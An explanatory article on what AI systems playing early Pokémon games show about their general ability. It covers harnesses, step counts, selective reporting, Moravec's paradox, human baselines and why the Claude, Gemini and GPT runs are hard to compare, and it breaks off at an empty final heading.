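# What an AI system's success at a game shows about its general ability

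## What is an AI game demonstration, and what could it be evidence of?

In an AI game demonstration, an AI system tries to play a game made for people, and someone streams, records or describes the attempt in public as evidence of what the system can do. Since February 2025 the best-known demonstrations have used the early Pokémon games, which Nintendo published for its Game Boy handheld in the 1990s. Most of the players have been large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text by training on very large amounts of text. These models can now also take in images and operate software. AI companies publicize the results. Google's chief executive praised a Pokémon win by the company's Gemini model on stage at its 2025 developer conference, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026.

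The series began with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), a post by the company, reported that the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, then publicly streamed further attempts on Twitch under the name Claude Plays Pokémon.

### One step of a run

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. To play a game, it needs software that shows it the game, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. This software is called a harness, though some developers call it a scaffold. A run is one attempt at a game by one model in one harness. At each step of a run, the model receives the state of the game and responds with an action.

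Each step on the Claude stream went roughly as follows. The harness captured a picture from an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, and sent it to the model with standing instructions, the model's saved notes and the recent history of play. It also added some facts from the game's memory because the model often misread the coarse pixel graphics, as Hershey explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. The model then wrote a paragraph of reasoning. In one that Engadget reproduced, a wild Zubat had interrupted the walk to a map position, and the model concluded that it should flee to save resources. The model then gave a button press, which the harness passed to the emulator, and the cycle started again with a new picture. The model received nothing between pictures, so it could not notice events as they happened, such as its character walking into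 a tree.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and tens of thousands of steps produce far more than that, so harnesses use notes and summaries. In one small, fully documented example, an independent programmer published the code and logs of a July 2026 run with the post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it had one tool to press buttons and another to overwrite the notes. After every twenty turns, the harness requested a short summary of progress and deleted the rest of the history, including the pictures, but kept the notes. Anything the model had not written down was lost. Bad note-keeping could also undo progress. On the 2025 stream, Claude once deleted all its notes on a cave after wrongly concluding that it had got through.

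In the July 2026 run, the model pressed an average of 3.3 buttons per call. A step can contain one button press or enough to walk down a whole corridor, so runs with the same step count can differ in how many buttons the model pressed.

### The game

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game from 1996. Pokémon Blue is nearly identical to it, and FireRed is a later remake. The player crosses a map of towns and connecting routes, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Fights are turn-based, with matchups similar to rock-paper-scissors. For example, water attacks do double damage to fire creatures. The player earns a badge for beating each of the eight gym leaders.

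The early part of the game has an almost fixed order. The player picks a first creature in Pallet Town, runs an errand for Professor Oak, crosses Viridian Forest and beats the first gym leader, Brock. A cave called Mt. Moon then leads to Cerulean City and the second gym leader, Misty. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) puts the end of Cerulean City at about 20% of the way through the game. After that, more of the map is accessible, and players can do many of the tasks in different orders.

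AI systems have often found the mazes and puzzles harder than the fights. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, lists several: floors in the Rocket Hideout that spin the player in a set direction, a Safari Zone that limits the number of steps, the long maze of Route 13, and caves full of boulders. In the last of these caves, Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. The player must then beat four trainers in a row, called the Elite Four, followed by the Champion. A player who loses to the Champion has to fight all four again. Beating the Champion puts the player's team into the Hall of Fame and ends the story.

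Reaching that ending is full completion. Anything less is partial completion, which people measure in milestones, fixed points such as earning a badge or leaving a cave. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* estimates that a person needs about 25 hours to finish the game.

### Games as tests before language models

AI researchers have used games for decades because games have clear rules and, often, strong human opponents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go about a decade ago. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, gave researchers a common benchmark for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) credit it with setting off ten years of progress. Later systems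 mastered poker and reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map. Engineers built or trained each of these systems for a particular game, so the results supported only the conclusion that a certain method can produce an expert at a certain game. The same applies to the agent of Pleines and colleagues, a small network that learned to play Pokémon Red from rewards for reaching new places, healing creatures and finishing events. Its success gives no reason to expect that it could do an unrelated task, such as writing an email.

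Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general language model. Hershey aimed to give it as little preparation for the game as possible, so a success might draw on abilities that the model also uses elsewhere. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University gave Mint a second reason for interest: ordinary tests grade single answers to single questions, while Pokémon tracks decisions and progress toward a goal over a long time, which is closer to the work that people now give AI systems. But this kind of test also raises doubts that nobody had about Deep Blue. The model's training text may have included guides to the game, and the harness may do some of the playing. Finishing Pokémon Red is also a less demanding standard than beating Kasparov at chess, because ordinary players finish the game all the time.

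### The main demonstrations

Claude's three badges prompted outside developers to build rival streams, which later received some support from the AI companies. Joel Zhang's Gemini Plays Pokémon was the first to finish the game, in May 2025. Jonathan Verron's GPT Plays Pokémon followed with two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. TechRadar reported the GPT-5 run under the headline *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Viewers of Claude's stream recorded its finish in May 2026. A month later, Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only screenshots.

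Two results from autumn 2026 are of a different type. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes Jev, a system that picks from a list of options and is not a language model. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote that list when Jev got stuck. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, that measures how fast they reach the first badge.

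| Date | Model | Game | Furthest point | Who ran it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Third badge | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished, 813 hours | Joel Zhang | *Gemini 2.5* |
| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished, 406.5 hours | Joel Zhang | *Gemini 2.5* |
| 2025 | o3 | Red | Finished, 18,184 steps | Jonathan Verron | TechRadar |
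| 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Finished, 6,470 steps | Jonathan Verron | TechRadar |
| By March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Victory Road | David Hershey, Anthropic | Karten and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished | David Hershey, Anthropic | Viewers of the stream |
| June 2026 (announced) | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 23 September 2026 | Jev, with Claude Opus 5 | Red | Finished | Andrew Boyd | Tom's Hardware |
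| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | Blue | First badge | Benchmark's researchers | *SpeedrunBench* |

The rows are not a ranking. Karten and colleagues complain that the 2025 demonstrations could not be meaningfully compared because they used different games, harnesses and criteria. Even steps are counted differently. Pleines and colleagues count each button press as a step, while one GPT-5 step could include many presses. This is why GPT-5 finished the whole game in 6,470 steps, while Pleines and colleagues' skilled human players needed about 11,000 just to reach Cerulean City.

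### Four claims

People draw very different conclusions from one and the same demonstration. In order of rising strength, they are:

1. This run happened.
2. This model in this harness gets this far reliably.
3. This model is better than its predecessor.
4. Models have become more capable in general.

Establishing that a run happened requires a record of it. A weeks-long live stream is a good record because it also shows the failures. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the video that accompanied the Fable 5 announcement is a 52-second time-lapse, and Anthropic released no harness code, step count, cost or number of attempts with it. The programmer who attempted the replication used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. That run won the first badge after 1,785 turns and $65.40, and stopped at a cap of 2,000 turns. This makes Anthropic's claim more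 believable, but it only checks the opening of the game. The programmer thinks the rest is a question of budget. That may be true, though Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road and then got stuck there.

The record should also show what people did while the model played. Zhang kept changing the harness during Gemini's first run, so the 813 hours partly measure his own progress as a developer. He stopped changing the harness before the second run.

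Estimating a system's reliability requires repeated runs. Suppose that a system finishes the game with probability *p* each time, and that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. The chance of *n* successes in *n* runs is then *p*ⁿ. By the usual 5% convention, one success in one run rules out only values of *p* below 0.05. Two successes in two runs rule out values below about 0.22, and ten in ten rule out values below about 0.74. Ten runs at the pace of Gemini's second one would take more than five months if they ran one after the other, which partly explains why developers publish single runs.

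Repeated tests can reveal failures that a video of one good episode would not show. Pleines and colleagues trained their agent five times and tested each version in 30 episodes at every checkpoint. The standard agent got past Brock and reached Mt. Moon in up to 97% of episodes but beat Misty in only 27% (players can skip her for a while, so difficulty does not explain the whole drop). When the agent started with a different creature, Bulbasaur, it reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City.

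Still, a full playthrough is more than a single trial. It contains many fights and dozens of places to get lost, so a model that gets through all of them has shown some of its skills many times. Luck matters most where a single omission blocks all further progress. For example, one of Claude's more promising runs in 2025 ended because the model did not recognize that it had to talk to a character named Bill.

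Selective reporting makes the problem worse. It means publishing only some runs, games or measures, so that the published part misrepresents the whole. A system that finishes one run in ten has an 88% chance of finishing at least once in twenty attempts. If its developer shows only that finish, viewers will take it for typical. The run is genuine, but nobody can estimate how often the system succeeds unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

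A claim of improvement is about relative success, which is a result judged against another model, usually an earlier one. Absolute success is a result judged against the task itself or a human standard. A model can do well by one measure and poorly by the other. Anthropic's 2025 post showed a large relative gain, from a Claude 3.0 Sonnet that could not leave the house where the game begins to a successor that won three badges, but the successor still did not come near finishing a children's game. In *SpeedrunBench*, Opus 5 won the first badge in 160,021 frames of game time, about three times as fast as Grok 4.6, which needed 477,140. The human record is around 40,435 frames, a quarter of Opus 5's time.

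A record is a demanding standard, though. When Karten and colleagues timed people on Pokémon Emerald, a later game, their best speedrunner reached the first gym in 18 minutes and average players took 82. So taking four times as long as an expert may be ordinary for a person.

A comparison between two models is evidence that one is better only if both play the same game in the same harness with the same step limit, and each plays more than once. The size of the gain also depends on the measure. According to TechRadar's figures, o3 took 2.8 times as many steps as GPT-5 but only a little over twice as many days of play.

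The claim that models have become more capable in general needs evidence from outside the game. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected the abilities behind Claude's progress to matter far beyond games, and Neubig's point about long tasks gives some reason to think so. But Karten and colleagues found that language models' results in competitive Pokémon battles were almost unrelated to their results on 49 standard tests. They count this in favour of their benchmark, because it measures something the other tests miss. If the scores are nearly unrelated, though, a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the others. The finding covers only battles between teams, so it doesn't show how results in the long story mode would compare. Anyone making the general claim also has to rule out narrower explanations of the gain, such as a better harness, a walkthrough in the training data or deliberate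 practice on the game.

A stalled run by one model in one harness is likewise not enough to conclude that the model cannot play the game, let alone that systems of its kind never will. Christian Mathiesen, one of the developers who tried Jev in September 2026, first let it choose the buttons directly, and it never left Pallet Town. In Boyd's harness, which gave it a list of options, Jev reached the Hall of Fame that same month.

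## What does it tell us that a child can finish the game?

Nintendo made Pokémon Red for children. Players can take as long as they like to think, and if they lose a fight, they can heal and try again. So when one of the most advanced AI models spends days failing to get into a building, many viewers conclude that it can't be very intelligent. They assume that a task that is easy for people should also be easy for a machine.

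### Easy for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason to doubt this assumption. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that by 1965, computers could prove theorems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He attributed this to evolution, which had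 improved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. People don't notice how good they are at seeing because everyone can do it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested it and that the evidence comes from a biased selection of tasks. AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, and in tasks where the reverse is true, such as searching the web. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices). Leaving those out guarantees an inverse relationship between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines. He adds that computer vision was a standard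 example of the paradox until machines improved dramatically at it around 2012.

This is a good objection to using the paradox as a forecast, but it doesn't support the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The Pokémon case depends only on a weaker claim, made by Erdil (2024) in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

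Even experts on the Claude stream have struggled to predict which parts of the game would be hard. In 2025, The Information reported that David Hershey expected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have great trouble with the Safari Zone and its step limit. Claude Opus 4.5 later got through that area in about 8,000 steps of the harness, but it needed just over 50,000 in Silph Co., an office building where the key it was looking for lay on the floor.

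### What a player already knows

A child who starts Pokémon Red knows a lot that the game never explains. They see small patches of pixels as doors, trees or people, and they expect doors to open, keys to fit locks and ladders to lead somewhere. They also remember yesterday's play without having to write it down.

Models have had gaps in all of this. According to viewers of the stream, Opus 4.5 never worked out that walking in front of a trainer starts a fight, and treated these fights as random. Opus 4.7 mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out how to use the key card it had found.

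*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on such knowledge by taking it away. The researchers built a small browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made other versions, most of which changed only the graphics. Each version had its own group of 120 adult players, recruited through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers told the players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but did not tell them the goal.

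| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
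| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the version without any of the visual cues, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could finish only by memorizing the game. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how hard that version was.

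Dubey and colleagues checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at by running a reinforcement learning agent, which starts without any knowledge of the world, on versions of a simpler game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what could be walked on made no significant difference to the agent. It did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in preference for visual similarity. So most of the human slowdown came from lost knowledge. Without that knowledge, the agent took about 4 million actions to finish a game that people finished in about 3,000.

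These participants were adults, but Dubey and colleagues cite research on infants suggesting that the most useful knowledge in their experiment is also the earliest to develop. Babies have a basic notion of separate objects at two months, and by about two years they can recognize individual objects quickly and accurately. A child old enough to play Pokémon has had this knowledge for years.

People also learn the rest of a game quickly. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, asked 127 people to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. The participants had not played the game before and knew only which keys to use. They did better than random play within the first minute, and within a few minutes they passed the score that DDQN, a reinforcement learning program, reached after 115 hours of play. In two of the games, Frostbite and Venture, they also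 beat its score after 920 hours. The researchers had picked those two because people were known to outperform the program at them, and the other two because the program was known to outperform people.

One result from Tsividis and colleagues seems to conflict with Dubey and colleagues' findings. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. With the birds, fish and other animals blurred, players averaged 417 points in their first game, against 356 for players with the normal picture, but the difference was not significant. This makes sense because players can guess from a picture of a key what to do with it, but not from a picture of a bird that it will shove them across the ice, as birds do in Frostbite. The blurred animals also stood out as separate objects, and the ice and igloos remained recognizable. In both experiments, general expectations about objects seem to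 matter more than knowing what each object is called.

Information about the particular game helped players a great deal. Those who first read Frostbite's manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, and those who watched a video of less than 90 seconds averaged 1,144. A model that has read guides to Pokémon may have a similar advantage.

Programmers can also give a machine some of what people bring to a game. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes EMPA, a program that builds a model of a game's rules and uses it to explore and plan. EMPA learned about as efficiently as people on most of 90 games, while two deep reinforcement learning programs learned orders of magnitude more slowly.

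### The tree and the switch

When a language model gets stuck, it's often hard to tell whether its vision, memory or reasoning has failed. Two episodes from the Claude stream illustrate this. Both accounts come from viewers, who could read the model's reasoning as it played, and nobody ran a controlled test.

The entrance to the fourth gym is behind a small tree, which the player must remove with a move called Cut. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 steps walking around the top of the gym looking for a way in. It tried to cut through the gym's roof, so it knew that Cut was involved. Eventually it left to do something else. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

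Poor sight alone can't explain this, because the same model, with the same eyesight, failed for four days and then succeeded. Viewers also saw it walk past the tree while looking for an open path, then spot the tree minutes later on the way back. What it was looking for seems to have determined which parts of the picture it used. People also miss things this way. In a well-known experiment, many people watching a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. But people don't usually go on missing something for four days. Someone walking around the same building for the tenth time would question whether there was an open path, so I would count missing the tree mainly as a failure of reasoning, triggered by a lapse of attention.

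The switch was part of the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, where Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck for months. Some viewers said the model couldn't see the switches and solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Another viewer disagreed, pointing out that the model did mention a tile that looked different from the rest in its reasoning, but usually took it for an item or dismissed it as floor decoration. The second account is more convincing because it relies on what the model wrote.

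A player who needs somewhere to put a boulder and sees one odd-looking tile on the floor should try that tile first. Opus 4.6 mostly didn't, which is a failure of reasoning. Its poor memory made the problem worse. A child who has picked up items for 20 hours knows what they look like and would see at once that the tile isn't one. The model did once write down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its notes.

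Vision probably played some part too, since Opus 4.7, which could see better, recognized the switches and finished the game. But it too spent nearly a day on one puzzle before it worked out that it had to keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes recorded a switch in that direction.

A proper diagnosis would change one thing at a time. In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) do this with six games and a harness whose aids for perception, memory and reasoning can be switched on and off separately. Across 13 models, they found weaknesses in reading the state of the game from the picture, reflection, reasoning about space and time, and handling long contexts. That fits the Claude episodes, where no single weakness explains everything.

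### Two conclusions that go too far

A child's ability to finish a game that a model can't doesn't show that the model is unintelligent, because the game doesn't require the same things of both. Dubey and colleagues' participants took eleven times as long without their visual cues, but this didn't mean they had become less intelligent. The researchers also made a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in addition to removing the cues. They found it extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

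A system that fails at games can also be good at other things. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, the games researcher Julian Togelius says that language models can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. The claim that they can't play is too sweeping, since several models have finished Pokémon, but the gap between the two skills is real, so a single scale from stupid to clever doesn't describe these systems very well.

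Still, only some of the failures can be blamed on blocky graphics. Opus 4.5 did not reconsider a plan that had failed for days, and Opus 4.6 threw away a note it needed. A person supervising a model on a long office task would care about both mistakes.

Finishing the game doesn't show that a model matches a child, because two players can reach the same result by very different methods. A child who sees the switch would not solve the puzzle by pushing a boulder onto every tile. A player can even score higher because it understands less. In another of Dubey and colleagues' experiments, 30 people played a game that contained a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. They assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

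A child who has finished a game can also use what they learned in other ways. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) gives examples such as losing as quickly as possible or teaching a friend to play. A model may be able to do these things too, but a recording of it finishing the game doesn't show whether it can.

### Why use a children's game at all?

Hershey argues that Pokémon is much less constrained than older test games such as Pong but still lets him measure progress in numbers. He also told Mint that building the harness taught him lessons about deploying Claude, which he shares with Anthropic's customers. The failures with the tree and the switch give some support to Graham Neubig's argument about long tasks, because a test made of separate questions would not have shown either one.

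In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Togelius notes that a language model first has to understand what the pixels mean, and says that games are interesting tests because they "reflect so much of human thinking". He gives most weight to games that the player has never seen. NYU Tandon's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports his finding that people learned unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model, and suggests that closing this gap may be the truest test of human-level intelligence. Pokémon, a famous game from 1996, is poorly suited to testing how well a model learns unfamiliar games.

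Hershey told Engadget in 2025 that a small set of extra skills might be enough for Claude to finish the game, and that the benchmark would not be very interesting after that. This is roughly what happened, if viewers are right that Opus 4.7 succeeded through a series of modest improvements rather than a leap in intelligence.

### Which people should the model be compared with?

"A child" is a vague human baseline. Some children finish Pokémon and others give up. The reporter for The Information got stuck in Mt. Moon at age eight, in the same cave where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent at least a day. Nobody can say whether a model has reached human level without specifying which people it is being compared with and how much practice and help they had.

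Atari research shows how much this choice matters. Researchers often report a human-normalized score, which puts random play at 0% and a chosen human at 100%:

human-normalized score = (program's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, random play in Frostbite scores about 66 points. The professional tester DeepMind used as its human benchmark averaged 4,335, while Tsividis and colleagues' first-time players averaged 356. Suppose a program scores 1,848, the same as people who had just read the manual. If random play counts as 0% and the human average as 100%, a developer could truthfully report that the program reaches 42% of human performance, measured against the tester, or 615%, measured against the first-time players.

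A program that beats DeepMind's human "expert" has beaten a tester who had practised each game for only two hours. Tsividis and colleagues found that novices reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of the four games, although the comparison favours the novices because it uses each novice's best score so far but the tester's average.

World-record holders have usually practised for far longer than a child who finishes the game. According to a rough comparison in *GDI* (2021), people can set Atari world records after a few months or years of play, while the program Agent57 needs the equivalent of tens of years to achieve similar results. So a program can match a record holder's score and still learn much more slowly.

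How well the second Gemini run of Pokémon in 2025 did depends on which human player it is compared with. It finished the game, so it did better than a novice who gives up in Mt. Moon. An average player also finishes, but in about 25 hours, while Gemini took 406.5, about 16 times as long. Part of that is the time the model takes to produce each answer, which is a poor measure of how well it plays. Gemini would be far slower than a record holder.

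## How much of the result comes from the software around the model?

When Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, it had more than the small screen and few buttons that a person playing on a Game Boy has. The software around it, called a harness, also gave it a map in text form, facts from the game's memory and a second copy of itself to plan routes. The result came from the model and the harness together. Other harnesses provide much less, so two developers can both truthfully say that their model beat Pokémon even if one model did far more of the work.

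### From a bare screen to a script

The simplest harnesses give a model screenshots, buttons and somewhere to keep notes. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed using only screenshots. David Hershey's earlier harness for Claude gave more help. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* points out that even the simplified version he released publicly sends the model information from the game's memory with each screenshot.

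Models from early 2025 needed help from the software around them. *Research Notes*, an April 2025 post by an anonymous programmer, describes attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 through the opening of Pokémon Red. The programmer started with Hershey's public harness and added one aid after another. In the bedroom where the game begins, the models usually headed for the bed or a plant, which they had confidently misidentified as the stairs. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real stairs more or less by accident.

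A harness can make a screenshot easier for a model to interpret by marking it up. The programmer printed coordinates on the screenshot because Claude had a tool for walking to a chosen square but couldn't identify the squares. Later versions also used colour, marking squares the player can't enter in red, open ground in cyan and characters in maroon. Without the colours, the models spent considerable time trying to walk through walls, and even with them they sometimes mistook open ground for a building and looked for its door.

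The software can read the game's memory to find which squares are open and colour them accordingly. The memory also holds the player's coordinates, the team's health and the name of the current town or route. Without the name, the models in *Research Notes* made up a location and acted on it. Even with it, they often gave reasons why the name must be wrong, until the programmer stressed in the instructions that it came straight from memory.

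A text map goes further by representing the surroundings as a grid of characters, so a model that reads pictures badly can still reason about where the walls are. This only works if the map is accurate. Joel Zhang's harness drew the map for Gemini, but in *Research Notes* the models had to draw their own. Those maps had inconsistent coordinates and often made no sense, and the programmer concluded that they probably did more harm than good.

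If the software includes a route-finding tool, the model names a destination and the tool works out the path. A common method is breadth-first search, which checks every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination. An ordinary program can do this without mistakes. The model still has to decide where to go, but not how to get around a wall.

Some harnesses also call a language model again with instructions for a specific job. A critic, for example, reads the recent play and offers hints when the main model seems stuck. In *Research Notes*, the critic helped more than it hurt, although it occasionally picked up one of the main model's mistakes and repeated it. Karten and colleagues built a harness with separate helpers for fighting battles, solving gym puzzles, diagnosing why the player is stuck and checking whether a goal is complete.

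Written guidance can be general advice or the answer to a puzzle. The *Research Notes* programmer advised Claude to explore mazes by "depth-first search", following one path to its end before trying another. Claude made a credible attempt at this in Viridian Forest but lost confidence just short of the exit. Zhang gave Gemini an answer when he told it that it had to talk to a certain Team Rocket member twice to get a key, though he defended the hint as a workaround for a bug that a later version of the game fixed.

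In the extreme case, a programmer writes the whole strategy and no model is needed. Readers commenting on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an essay from April 2025, mention PokéBotBad, a bot that finished the game in 1 hour and 48 minutes in February 2017. No human beat that time for almost a year. So a system can finish the game very quickly without any general ability if a person has worked out the strategy in advance.

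Harnesses can't be reliably ranked by the number of aids they contain, because extra help can make a system worse. Karten and colleagues found that access to Pokémon wikis sometimes hurt their system, because the model retrieved contradictory information or applied advice meant for a different version of the game. They left wikis out of their tests.

*SpeedrunBench* has a clearer example. In one type of test, the model writes a complete list of button presses, and the software replays it and reports how far it got. The model can then edit the list, normally for 200 rounds. On one level of a platform game, the researchers gave six models a slow route that worked and asked them to improve it. None cut the original time by more than about 12%. Five of the six were 3.8 to 4.9 times faster when they started from nothing. The sixth, GLM 5.2, could reach the goal only when it had the route.

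The benchmark's Pokémon results show how misleading such help can be. Each model started from Claude Opus 5's route to the first badge, which took about 396% of the human record time. After 200 rounds of editing, every model was still near 395%. These scores mostly reflect how well Opus 5 had played, so their similarity doesn't show that the models play Pokémon equally well.

### Claude against Gemini

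In April 2025, Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude and had used about 68,000 actions, compared with Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google's AI Studio, publicized Gemini's lead but mentioned that its harness, the software around the model, was different. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* examined the differences between the two harnesses.

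Both harnesses gave the model advice on playing, annotated screenshots, facts read from the game's memory, a place to save text, a route-finding tool and a critic. They also summarized the history when it grew too long. The details below come from that essay and from Karten and colleagues, who also describe Jonathan Verron's harness for OpenAI's models.

| Kind of help | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon | GPT Plays Pokémon |
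|---|---|---|---|
| Facts added to the picture | Location, open squares, team's statistics | Positions of objects, properties of squares, open squares | Location, team's statistics, money, colours of squares |
| Text map | None | Harness supplies it | Model builds its own small map |
| Movement | Tool walks to a chosen square on the screen | Second copy of Gemini plans longer routes | Model enters button presses |
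| Notes | Files with summaries and a knowledge base | Notepad, map markers and a "mental map" | List of goals and a notepad |

The essay's author thought that Gemini's labels and text map gave it a significant advantage, because neither model could read the screen well, but that Claude arguably had the better route-finding tool. A reader disagreed about the tool because it could reach only squares on the screen. If a wall continued past the edge, Claude had to work out how to get around it. Gemini's planner could cross half a map, although Zhang did not let it enter unexplored squares. The reader is probably right about mazes, which are hard because the way out isn't in view.

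Gemini's attempts at the Rocket Hideout maze support this. It became so confused there that Zhang told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze, but it left the floor anyway. On 14 April, he added the route planner, and Gemini solved the maze. The planner was another instance of Gemini that carried out a breadth-first search in its own reasoning, but Zhang had chosen that method.

Zhang warned against treating the streams as a contest, writing on his Twitch page, "Please don't consider this a benchmark for how well an LLM can play Pokemon". When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

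*Research Notes* offers a rough test of his explanation because its programmer ran the models in nearly the same harness. Gemini was somewhat better at recognizing objects, while Claude was quicker to notice that something it had said earlier was nonsense. The programmer wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better overall, and suspected that its lead on the streams might be due to one tree that Claude couldn't distinguish from the others. o3 had some of the most impressive moments, including a very fast start, but it once misplaced the Poké Balls in Professor Oak's lab by a couple of squares and spent hundreds of actions there without correcting the mistake.

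These were informal tests of the early game. Each 2,000 steps cost around $30, so the programmer could not afford many long runs. The programmer also had to adjust the shared harness to send some information in a separate message, because o3 didn't reliably read tool results. Still, the results fit Zhang's view better than the view that Gemini was far ahead as a player.

Gemini's second full run used the same model as its first but took half as long, most likely because the harness was better, though luck may have helped. Zhang no longer changed the harness during the run, but he had already built into it what he learned from watching Gemini get stuck the first time. A fixed harness rules out help during a run, but a developer may still have designed it around that game.

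Later versions left more of this work to the model. By mid-2025, according to Karten and colleagues, Gemini could write its own tools and run code. The developer helps less in this setup because he no longer has to prepare each solution. But being able to run code can still help the model a great deal, since a model that writes a correct search program no longer has to find its way through a maze by reasoning alone. Gemini 3 Pro later finished Pokémon Crystal, the sequel. Judging how impressive that is would require knowing which tools Gemini wrote and which ones Zhang gave it.

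### What is a step?

GPT-5's reported 6,470 steps are cycles of Verron's harness, and their number depends on what the harness lets the model do in each one. TechRadar mistakenly described them as steps the game's main character had to take.

Suppose a game character has to walk 12 squares along a corridor, turn a corner and walk 8 more. If the harness accepts one button press at a time, the model needs 20 steps. If it accepts a sequence of presses, the same walk may take one or two. If the harness finds the route itself, the walk takes one step however long the corridor is.

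Helper models add another difficulty, because a developer can count only the main model's actions and leave out a critic's or route planner's reasoning. Records can also have gaps. The timer and action counter were not running for roughly the first 48 hours of Gemini's first stream. Zhang later corrected the timer but not the action count, because nobody knew how many actions were missing.

Karten and colleagues found that different projects reported "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions. GPT-5 needed relatively few cycles in Verron's harness, but its total doesn't show that it would need fewer than Gemini in the same harness, or that it took a shorter route through the game. The total therefore doesn't support TechRadar's headline that Claude and Gemini "aren't even close" to GPT-5.

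Hours are a poor substitute because all three streams pause the game while the model generates each answer, so the total depends heavily on the model's speed. *SpeedrunBench* instead counts frames of game time. A long corridor takes the same number of frames whether the model enters twenty single presses or one sequence. Frames make the speed of play comparable, but a low count can still be due to a good route-finding tool.

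### One task for many harnesses

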